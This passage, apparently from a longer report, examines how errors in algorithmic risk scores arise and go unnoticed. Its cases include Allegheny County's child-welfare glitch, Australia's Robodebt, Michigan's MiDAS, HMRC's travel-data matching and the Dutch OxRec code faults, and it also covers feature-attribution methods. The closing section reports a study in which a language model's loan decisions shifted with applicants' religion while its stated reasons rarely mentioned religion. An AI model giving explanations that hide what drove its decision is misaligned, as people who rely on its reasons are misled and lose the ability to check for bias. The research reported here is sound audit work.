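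In a newer experiment, decisions did vary with the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score beside the standard case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

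### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. A team can use a score to decide what to look into, and then make a decision that doesn't follow it. The lack of association between scores and decisions in Douglas County therefore may not mean that the score was useless. Grimon and Mills also found an almost flat relationship between the two, and the children in their trial still did better.

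Helpful changes may also be too rare to notice in a set of transcripts. In the trial, investigators found injuries in between one and two more children for every hundred referred. In Douglas County, two decisions changed, which is at least 1% of the referrals that came with a score. The changes in the two counties may therefore have been similar in scale, although nobody knows whether the two in Douglas County were improvements.

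The order of steps probably mattered too. Douglas County's teams opened the score after they had formed a view, when the easiest response to a surprising number was to explain it away. In the trial, a team member checked the score after someone had read the allegation aloud, and the team then deliberated until it agreed, so a surprising score could still influence which questions the team asked. But opening the score late protects a team's independent judgement, and moving it earlier might also make teams defer to it more.

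The workers' understanding of the tool also differed. Supervisors in the trial correctly recalled that the score summarised history and didn't cover every aspect of future risk, so the team still had to assess the current allegation. Many workers in Douglas and Allegheny counties were unsure what the model already included, so they could easily count the same fact twice or dismiss a score because of a fact the model had never used. Telling workers which records a model uses takes much less work than explaining every score, and it may provide part of the benefit. However, none of these studies randomly varied the training or the order of steps, and the counties differed in other ways.

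Even a well-trained team can't tell from the score alone that the model has used a wrong or irrelevant record. The Allegheny worker was able to discount the father's history only because the worker already knew he was in jail.

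## How wrong data enters a score and goes unnoticed

A wrong input is hard to notice because it usually produces an ordinary score. Suppose the model that flagged Marta Keller scores another claimant with the same values, except that he has moved once in two years, not twice. A clerk types 2 instead of 1. The extra move adds 0.5 to the weighted sum, which raises the probability of an overpayment from 49% to 61% and the score from 10 to 13. Both scores look ordinary, but the threshold is 12, so the typing error alone gets him flagged.

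A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on where it arose. The examples in this table are invented.

| Where the error arises | Example | Visible in the score? | Visible in the input values? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or misjudged answer | A clerk enters 2 moves instead of 1 | No | Yes, if the reviewer knows the person or the value is implausible | The form or file behind the answer |
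| Record matched to the wrong person | Wages of another Marta Keller | No | Only if they clash with something else on file | Name, birth date and identity number on the source record |
| Missing data read as zero | No rent record arrives, so the software enters €0 | No | Only if the screen separates "none" from "not known" | The source record, or the claimant |
| Stale data | An address from three years ago | No | Yes, if the value carries a date | A newer record |
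| Amount converted to the wrong period | A year's wages spread evenly over 12 months | No | Sometimes, if the screen shows the original total and its dates | Payslips |
| Error in the scoring code | A weight with a wrong digit | Rarely | No, because the values are right | An independent recalculation |

If a score changes when its inputs haven't, a reviewer can tell that something is wrong but not where. Code can also corrupt the features before the model uses them, as a glitch in Allegheny County did.

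Some wrong input values look plausible on the screen. If a claimant's record shows another person's wages, the figure can look normal because someone did earn it. A rent of €0 could mean that the claimant lives with her parents or that a landlord never sent a form.

### Glenn Rodríguez's disputed answer

A reviewer can know that an input is wrong without knowing how much it affected the score. In 2016, the New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He had a high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler publicised his case the following year.

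One of the questions asks whether the prisoner appears to have notable disciplinary issues. An assessor answered yes, although Rodríguez had gone about ten years without an infraction. Rodríguez found the mistake and disputed it before the board. But he couldn't show what his score would have been with the right answer, because the vendor treated the weights as a trade secret. He won parole in 2017.

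Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool built like Keller's model rates anyone above 50% as high risk and puts a prisoner at 55%. His weighted sum is then 0.20 above the boundary. If the disputed answer added 0.10 to that sum, he remains high risk after the correction. If it added 0.60, his probability falls to 40% and the label changes. A board needs to know both the weight of the answer and the distance to the boundary, and a prisoner can't supply either by proving that the answer is false.

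### A year's wages in six months

Rodríguez could at least point to a false answer. When software converts an amount to the wrong period, the amount itself is correct.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. A man works from July to December, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. After the job ends, he earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully reports zero and receives A$600 each time, or A$7,800 in all, so he owes the government nothing.

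The tax office has one figure for him, A$26,000 for the year. If the benefit agency divides it by 26, he appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. At that income, his benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150. The agency therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights when he claimed. The false debt is A$5,850, three-quarters of the benefit he received.

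The averaged income is A$1,000 too high in the fortnights when he claimed and A$1,000 too low in the fortnights when he worked. These errors cancel out over the year, but the false debt remains because he received no benefit while he was working, so there is nothing to offset it.

In Keller's case, the input values alone ("declared A$0, tax data A$1,000" for a fortnight in March) would probably mislead an officer. An officer who also saw the annual total and the dates of employment could divide the total by the 13 fortnights worked instead of all 26, and assign the wages to the right months. That works only if the employer reported the dates correctly and paid the same amount each fortnight. Otherwise the officer needs the payslips. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are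 especially exposed to this averaging error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### Robodebt

Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, Australia's national welfare agency averaged people's annual earnings over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the agency then invited each person to disprove the difference and demanded repayment from those who couldn't.

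The agency had compared benefit and tax records for years before that, but had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. The matching produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reprinted, staff examined the file, dealt with the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. This gave them access to the source records.

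The agency planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. It stopped using its powers to ask employers for records, which was the check most likely to expose a period error, and left recipients to find the records themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) lists this change among the scheme's main efficiencies.

A complainant the Ombudsman calls Ms C had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. In 2016 she used the online system and agreed with the total amounts on record, but couldn't work out how to correct the fortnightly figures. She received a debt of A$4,386.09. She had trouble getting payslips because one employer had closed and another had archived its documents. Meanwhile, a debt collector demanded the full sum. A manual reassessment reduced the debt to A$507.55.

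Nobody published a good national error rate at the time. In about 20% of cases the agency raised no debt after contact with the recipient, and critics called this the error rate. The Ombudsman rejected the label because earlier manual investigations had ended without a debt about as often. As an error rate, the figure also leaves out people like Ms C, who owed something but far less than the agency claimed, and people who never replied.

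The Ombudsman also accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the agency had when it raised them. But a debt calculated from averaged income can meet that standard and still be wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this inquiry, although the Royal Commission's case against her concerned legal advice about averaging, not these figures. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme's results were frequently inaccurate.

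In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count unlawful demands, and some of the people may have been overpaid. After a further settlement in June 2026, the cost to the government exceeded A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

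### MiDAS

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, a system that accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years without any human involvement (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*). The state added penalties of 400%, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a demand for $5,000.

People who sued over MiDAS said it made a smaller version of the Australian error by spreading a worker's wages evenly over the weeks of a quarter. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $300 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven when she was unemployed and claiming benefits.

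An audit later found that 93% of the fraud accusations were wrong. Some of the wrongly accused may still have been paid the wrong amount, because, as Gilman notes, MiDAS didn't distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of spreading wages, since the system had incomplete data and misleading notices too. More than a thousand of the accused went bankrupt. Even a brief look at the file by a staff member might have stopped many of the accusations.

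### Return journeys missing from the UK's travel data

A human decision doesn't help much if the person skips the useful check. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families who live in the UK. To find parents who had emigrated, it had the Home Office use airline passenger data to identify claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payments at the start of each. By April 2026, it had confirmed 59% of these claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

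The Home Office had warned that the data could not establish residency on their own. The matching treated a missing record of return as no return. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching also covered only flights, so parents who flew out and came back by ferry or train appeared never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who came home through Ireland and across the land border.

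Some of the travel records were wrong or belonged to someone else. GB News' *HMRC warning* quotes a childminder in Yorkshire who lost her payments although she had no passport and hadn't left the country in three years. A match to the wrong person would explain her case, though HMRC hasn't confirmed that this happened.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided whether to suspend payments. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched HMRC's payroll system for signs that the parent still worked in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the family. For the larger rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff. It considered the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

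The rollout also covered five years of travel instead of one, a change that HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer window made the matches more likely to include children born after the parent had supposedly left. HMRC checks residence when a parent first claims for a child, so a reviewer who saw the child's birth date next to the departure date would have had good reason to doubt the match.

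HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check at the end of October. By mid-November, HMRC had used it to automatically restore 5,327 payments, 22% of those it had stopped. The simpler check favoured claimants, so a few of these parents may not have been eligible. Still, HMRC already had evidence of UK work in its own system for roughly one in five of the families whose payments it had stopped, while it was asking the parents for travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from their doctor.

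HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. It is hard to tell from these figures how much worse the rollout was, because by then HMRC had begun to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

### Swapped formulas in OxRec

Correct inputs are no protection against faulty code. Dutch probation officers must complete OxRec for every suspect or offender they assess. The tool gives the probability that the person will reoffend within two years, with a label of low, medium or high, and both go into the officer's report for the court. For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security read the program code and found three faults that dated from the tool's introduction in 2018:

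- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who weren't in prison, and the other way round.
- It counted anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in predictions of general reoffending, where the published model has 0.571.

For people with short prison stays, two of the faults cancelled out. The software put them in the wrong group, and the swapped formulas then gave them the right calculation. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

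The probation service's changes to the model also caused problems. Its version treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, and officers had no way to record otherwise. An officer who knew that a man had psychoses might reasonably assume that the score took this into account. The service also defined 11 of the 13 variables differently from the original Swedish model. The Swedish model counted people as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. An officer could therefore answer truthfully and still enter a value that didn't fit the variable's weight.

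The inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of answers with and without the defects. For general reoffending, the defects changed the risk category in about 21% of cases, and roughly two-thirds of those changes made the risk look too low. For violent reoffending, they changed the category in about 6% of cases. Officers use OxRec about 43,500 times a year, so if real cases resembled the simulated ones, the defects put about 9,000 people a year in a different category of general risk from the one the model should have given them. The inspectorate didn't investigate how this affected officers' advice or judges' sentences.

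An officer could in principle have caught the faulty calculations, because the formulas and weights were public. But the software didn't display the weights, and the typical error in the probability of general reoffending was only about five or six percentage points, too small to look odd. Officers also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and they were asked for their final judgement immediately after the software displayed the result.

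In 2023 and 2024, officers' judgements agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. This doesn't prove that they deferred to the tool, because they might have reached many of the same judgements without it. But agreement with a miscalculated score gives little reason to think anyone was checking it. The probation service has since paused OxRec and plans to bring it back once the improvements are in place.

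### Showing where each value came from, and recalculating

A screen that shows the source and date of every input would make several of these errors easier to catch. For the man who worked from July to December, it could show "A$26,000, employer's annual return to the tax office, July to June; fortnightly figure calculated, not reported". The officer would then know that nobody had recorded earnings of A$1,000 for a fortnight in March. For a parent flagged by HMRC, it could show "no return flight found; ferry, rail and land crossings not searched". The second half matters most because it keeps the officer from mistaking a gap in the data for a fact about the family.

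Even with better labels, the data still has to be checked. When HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the beginning, added ferry and rail data, and removed cases where the child was born after the parent's supposed departure. It also gave parents a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any payment, so an eligible family flagged because of a data error would have some paperwork to do but would keep its payments.

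Once someone corrects an input, the system should recalculate the score and show the old and new results together. With both results, Rodríguez could have shown the board how much the disputed answer changed the score, even without knowing the weights. The correction also has to reach the database that supplied the value, or the same error may return with the next transfer.

Recalculating a score with the same software can't reveal faulty code. To find it, someone has to work through test cases independently, using the published formula, and compare the results with the live system's. The inspectorate recommends a similar check of the software after every change to an algorithm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Robodebt's income averaging was a design choice,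 so tests against the agency's own specification would not have flagged it.

Errors like these get harder to check with time. Ms C struggled to get her payslips after three years. In another Australian error involving pay periods, called "income apportionment", the agency spread wages evenly across days when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, a problem much like the one with Keller's four-weekly pay. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) put the unlawful debts at A$4.31 billion, owed by almost three million people, and reported that all of them needed recalculating. The median debt was A$330, and the debts were 19 years old on average.

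## The Allegheny County glitch: wrong scores and open case records

Faulty data distorted risk scores in Allegheny County's child-protection office from August 2016 until February 2019. Throughout, the staff who saw the scores could also open the correct records. This accident is the most direct field evidence on whether access to source records helps reviewers correct an algorithm.

### Two models, one number

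When someone reports a family to the county's hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the people involved and recommends whether to investigate. The records system holds hundreds of facts about them, including earlier referrals, time in jail and use of mental health services. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses such records to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

The county used the first version, which had two models, until November 2018. One model predicted removal from home within two years, as the Colorado tools do. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again in that time if the county didn't investigate. The software converted each probability to a score on a scale with about 5% of referrals at each point. It displayed only the highest score any child in a referral had on either model.

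Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give the example of a referral with two children. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener sees only the highest score, 15, and can't tell which child it refers to or whether it indicates a risk of removal or only of another report. A custody dispute can produce repeated reports without serious abuse, which is one reason the developers dropped the model for predicting another report from the next version.

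If any child's removal score was 18 or higher, the tool also labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate.

### Zeros in the data

The glitch occurred because some of the live database queries that supplied the models' inputs wrongly returned zero. For example, a model could receive a count of zero for a family with five earlier referrals, although a screener who opened the file would see all five.

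The scores were later recalculated from corrected inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) call the recalculated score the "assessed" score and compare it with the "shown" score that had been on the screen. A few of the differences have a cause other than the glitch. For example, the county might have named a different person as the perpetrator after the call.

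*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis by the same researchers, breaks down the scores for 10,946 referrals. The score shown was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%. Most errors were small, with about 10% of cases off by more than five points, but even a small error could remove the mandatory label. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the label, 1,958 did not, while 41 other referrals carried it wrongly.

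### What the screeners did

The 2020 paper covers 11,802 referrals in which the tool displayed a score and the screener had a choice. Screeners clearly paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but among families whose assessed score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They sometimes overrode the label, though, declining to investigate about 34% of the referrals that carried it and 43% of those that carried it wrongly.

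The difference was much larger among families with shown scores of 11 to 15. Screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated roughly the same share whatever score was on the screen, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

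The investigations suggest that many of these decisions were good. Among investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, investigators never see the score, so it couldn't have swayed them directly. But they can consult the same family history as the screeners, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. Across all scores, the share of investigations that led to a new case rose only from 18% before the tool to 21% after it.

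### Why the records may have helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners' continued access to the call and the records was a key factor. The records system still held the correct values while the model was receiving zeros. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced, so they knew how to interpret the records themselves.

The researchers leave open what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. If the screen had listed "earlier referrals: 0" for the family with five, a screener who had just read the file would have noticed the contradiction, and the county might have found the fault much sooner. But another screener might have accepted the zero and never opened the file. She would then have been worse off than with the score alone, because she would also have been misinformed about the family's past.

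According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, screeners didn't know about the fault. A screener who thought a 12 was too low couldn't tell from the score alone whether a query had failed or the model gave less weight to history than she did. She could correctly override the score for one family without learning anything that would help the county fix the scores of others.

### Did screeners see through the errors?

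Neither version of the study measures which records the screeners opened, so we can't conclude that they found what the model had missed by looking in the files. All of them also had information from the call, and an alarming call could have led to an investigation even if nobody had looked at the file.

Separating the two would require varying access to the records, but Grimon and Mills varied only access to the score. A full test would also need wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that introducing such errors in a randomised field trial would be unethical.

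The fault also didn't affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero, so the errors probably fell mainly on families with a longer history. Those families may have differed in other ways, including in what callers said about them. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

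They used regressions to compare referrals with the same assessed score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families with underestimated scores as for families with correct ones. If screeners had merely seen through the errors, they would have treated the two groups alike. Once the county investigated, the odds that it offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high for families with underestimated scores.

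These families were therefore probably in more trouble than even the corrected score implied, and screeners seem to have responded partly to something it didn't capture, which may have come from the file or the call. The results are good evidence that screeners didn't blindly follow the scores they saw, but much weaker evidence that the records were the reason.

Screeners investigated more of the highest-risk families after the tool arrived, even though most of those families were missing the label. Fogliato and colleagues note that the scores screeners saw for these families were usually still fairly high. They also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general, much as Grimon and Mills suspected in Colorado. If so, the tool may have prompted screeners to look at the records that let them correct its errors.

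### Scores that were too high

Screeners were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. Over most of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which used a slightly later set of referrals, found that at the same displayed score, an underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while an overestimate lowered it by only about 4.

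One likely reason is that facts in the file conflict with a score that is too low. To catch a score that is too high, a screener has to notice that the file contains too little to justify it, without knowing what the score is based on. Staff may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly.

The 57% figure for wrongly labelled referrals is especially uncertain because the reanalysis found only 41 such referrals. In a sample that small, an observed rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 72%.

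The reanalysis also found weak evidence of automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly labelled families as for similar families with correct scores and no label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. Both are compatible with the 2020 finding, because screeners could override wrong labels more often than right ones and still investigate families they otherwise would not have investigated.

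### Screeners who had never worked without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would correct it as well as those who had worked without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after its introduction, with 16 junior screeners who started afterwards. The paper also included 49 temporary screeners.

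Junior screeners relied only slightly more on the score than senior staff did. Each extra point raised the chance that they would investigate by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior staff. They were just as good at correcting scores that were too low. Among referrals without the mandatory label, an underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by about 15 percentage points for junior screeners and 14 for senior and temporary staff.

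Learning the job without a score therefore doesn't seem to have been essential. This is encouraging for offices with high staff turnover, but the newcomers may have picked up habits from experienced colleagues, who still handled about 40% of referrals. And if alarming calls explain most of the pattern, newcomers could have responded to those calls without any skill at reading records.

### Judging screeners by the wrong scores

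The fault could also have misled an auditor who had only the shown scores into thinking that screeners treated Black and white children with equal risk differently. While it lasted, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about Black children than one about white children with the same shown score. But the scores for Black children were more often too low, and the gap shrank to 0.2 points once the analysis took the type of error into account.

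The corrected scores also leave it unclear whether screeners made better decisions than the tool. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran an earlier study after the county sent them an updated dataset. In the original study, the tool alone appeared more accurate (51.0%) than screeners using it (46.5%). In the rerun, the screeners were more accurate (50.4%) than the tool alone (48.4%). The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

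Estimates from the glitch also vary with how researchers select and count cases. The 2020 paper reports an overall investigation rate of about 45% both before and after the tool's introduction, while the reanalysis reports 63% before and 57% after. Both analyses and the later study of experience show that screeners investigated more of the underestimated families, so this finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

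### A new default for low scores

During the period that the glitch studies cover, a low score carried no default decision. By 2024, the software selected "screen out" (no investigation) by default if a referral scored 12 or less and all the children were at least seven years old. Supervisors can override this, and the county says they regularly do. Screeners had been best at correcting scores that were wrongly low, but if queries wrongly returned zeros again, some families would get a default against investigation as well as a low score.

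## Feature lists and explanations: how they are made and what they leave out

One call screener in Allegheny County suggested showing the three biggest influences on each score. If the score is a weighted sum, as Marta Keller's is, software can make this list by multiplying each feature's weight by its value.

This method has a flaw. Every claim has gone some time since its last check, so that feature appears to count against everyone, including people whom the city checked recently. A better list compares the claim with a typical one. For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the contribution as the weight times the difference between the value and its average. With invented averages, Keller's list becomes:

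| Feature | Weight | Keller | Weight × value | Average claim | Weight × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap | 2.4 | 0.85 | 2.04 | 0.05 | +1.92 |
| Address changes | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.4 | +0.80 |
| Months since last check | 0.03 | 14 | 0.42 | 20 | −0.18 |

The time since Keller's last check now counts slightly in her favour. The contributions add up to 2.54, the difference between her sum (0.46) and the average claim's (−2.08). They aren't percentage points, and their effect on the probability depends on where a claim starts. Adding 1.92 raises the probability from 11% to 46% for an average claim, but from 50% to 87% for a claim that starts at even odds.

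The list also depends on the comparison group. Suppose claims that were almost flagged have an average income gap of 0.6, two address changes and 20 months since the last check. Measured against this group, Keller's income gap contributes 0.60 and her address changes contribute nothing.

When US lenders tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal, they must choose whom to compare them with. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official guidance allows comparison with all applicants or with those at or just above the passing score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prefer the second group because the applicant wants to know why the application failed. An officer who wonders why a claim was flagged could likewise compare it with claims that were nearly flagged, although this hides whatever the flagged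 and nearly flagged claims have in common.

### Shapley values

In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so there is no single weight to multiply. A common solution is the *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 method for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. The software starts with a reference claim and switches its features, one at a time, to the values in the actual claim. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders of switching.

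For feature i among d features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. With two features, this reduces to:

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Suppose a model adds 10 points when a claimant has both an income gap and a recent move, and otherwise adds nothing. If a claimant with both is compared with someone who has neither, the first feature switched adds 0 points and the second adds 10, so each feature gets 5 when the two orders are averaged. If the same claimant is compared with someone who has moved but has no income gap, the gap gets all 10 points and the move gets none. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use an equivalent example in *Local Additive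 Feature Attribution* to show that two feature lists can differ even when neither contains an error.

An exact calculation requires the output for every possible group of features, which means about a million groups for 20 features. The model in Douglas County had 460 predictors. Software therefore usually uses a sample of groups, though a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

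Dividing a joint effect between features can lead a reviewer to overlook the entry most worth checking. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a list of the top two reasons includes only late payments and enquiries. Correcting a false entry for credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

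Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear harmless.

### When features overlap

To calculate v(S), the software has to fill in values for the features outside S. It can take these values from the whole population, or only from claims that match the current one on the features in S. The two methods can give considerably different results when features are correlated.

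*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a two-feature case that is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone who has changed jobs and 0 for everyone else, ignoring whether they have moved house. Half of all claimants have changed jobs, half have moved, and the two facts agree in 90% of claims. For a claimant who has done both, the population method gives 0.5 to the job change and 0 to the move. The matching method gives 0.3 to the job change and 0.2 to the move, even though the model ignores moves, because knowing only that the claimant moved raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9.

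Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicted deaths within five years. They had left out body mass index, but the matching method still assigned it importance because it was correlated with features such as waist size. They prefer the population method for explaining a particular model's decision. When they set loan applicants' top-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much faster if the population method had ranked the features. But they note that the matching method can help reveal when a model indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic that its developer excluded.

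The population method, however, can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work history. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the model's outputs for these invented people affect the explanations for real ones. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate against real people while its explanations show no sign of it.

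### "The flag would not have appeared if..."

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Keller's claim would not have been flagged if her reported May earnings had been below about €1,810, if she had moved once instead of twice, or if the city had last checked her claim five months ago instead of fourteen.

All three statements are true, so a designer has to choose which to show. The last one involves a feature that counted slightly in her favour when her claim was compared with an average one. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that counterfactuals often highlight features that rank low on other lists. This could help an officer look for an error that would reverse the result, but it doesn't show which error is likely.

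The software can also show similar past cases. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes pairing a typical case that resembles the applicant's with a contrasting one with a different result. The comparison is useful only if the software measures similarity well. Keller's closest matches might be people with large income gaps who had hidden a second job, because the software can't search for other people paid every four weeks.

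### What an accurate list leaves out

Even if the city calculates every contribution exactly, the officer sees only how the model used the values it received. For the claimant whose number of moves a clerk mistyped, the list would show +0.80 for address changes instead of +0.30, with no sign of the error.

If the pay cycle isn't on the list, the officer can't tell whether the model gave it little weight or never received it. Caseworkers in Douglas County had the same problem with parents' criminal records, and a list of top features wouldn't have solved it without a list of everything the model used.

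A feature's name also may not show what it stands for. "Address changes" might be a proxy for youth, for insecure housing or for having left a violent partner. To find out, someone has to compare the feature with information about those circumstances, which the city may not have.

A large contribution also doesn't mean that the feature causes overpayments. People who move may often report changes late, or investigators may have looked harder at them in the past and so found more overpayments. Sarpong and Commey say that published papers have wrongly treated such contributions as causes, or as the amount by which the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit.

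### Why two methods rank the same case differently

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods to the same models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One model was a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with twenty features.

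The choice of explanation method can determine whether a reviewer notices a sensitive feature. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* compared Shapley values with LIME on income data. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the case. It consistently ranked sex and marital status higher, while the Shapley method tended to rank race and occupation higher.

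*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that most of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from differences in what they measure, not in their quality. A formula from Sarpong and Commey makes this plausible. Suppose a score equals 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. At x = 1, the slope is only 0.034, so a method based on the slope rates the feature as nearly irrelevant. But raising x from 0 to 1 increased the score by 0.993, so a method that compares the score with its value at x = 0 attributes almost all of it to the feature.

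Both numbers are correct, but an officer who sees one list can't tell which question it answers. Data scientists may not know either. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its output in ordinary prose, which is much easier to read than a table of contributions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is *plausible* if people find it coherent, *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output, and useful if it helps people do their task. People can find a fluent explanation coherent even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its output.

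To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can change one fact and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. But when the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses gave religion as a reason. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

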